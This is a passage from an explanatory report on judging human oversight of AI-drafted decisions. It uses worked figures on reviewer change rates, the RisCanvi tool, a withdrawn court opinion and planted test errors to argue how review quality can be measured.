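A low rate of change can mean good drafts or careless reviewers, as with the AI Arbitrator. In the example, good reviewers who check every draft change 395 results, or about 4 per cent, and poor ones change 195, or about 2 per cent. If a better system made only 100 errors and the good reviewers had the same success rates, they would change 159 results, or 1.6 per cent. That is close to the rate for the poor reviewers, who miss four errors out of five.

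A regulator would not solve the problem by requiring reviewers to change at least 5 per cent of drafts, because reviewers could comply by changing correct results. The 3.2 per cent disagreement rate for RisCanvi is just as hard to interpret. Given the system's poor record on high-risk prisoners, the low rate looks like blind approval, but officials who disagreed more often might not have predicted reoffending any better.

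Counting changed results also misses errors in the reasons. After Neals withdrew his opinion in the CorMedix case, he issued a corrected one that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. A table of outcomes would record no change, although the errors in the first opinion were serious enough for him to withdraw it. An entity should therefore publish changes to the result separately from changes to the reasons, and break both down by which party gained.

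Comparing drafts with decisions that people made without them would help to interpret the rate. An ADR entity could also add drafts with deliberate mistakes to the reviewers' normal work, such as a six-month warranty in place of the contract's two years, and remove these drafts before they reach a party. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes is near the 60 per cent in the example, and one who catches four is near the 20 per cent at which reviewing every draft is almost useless.
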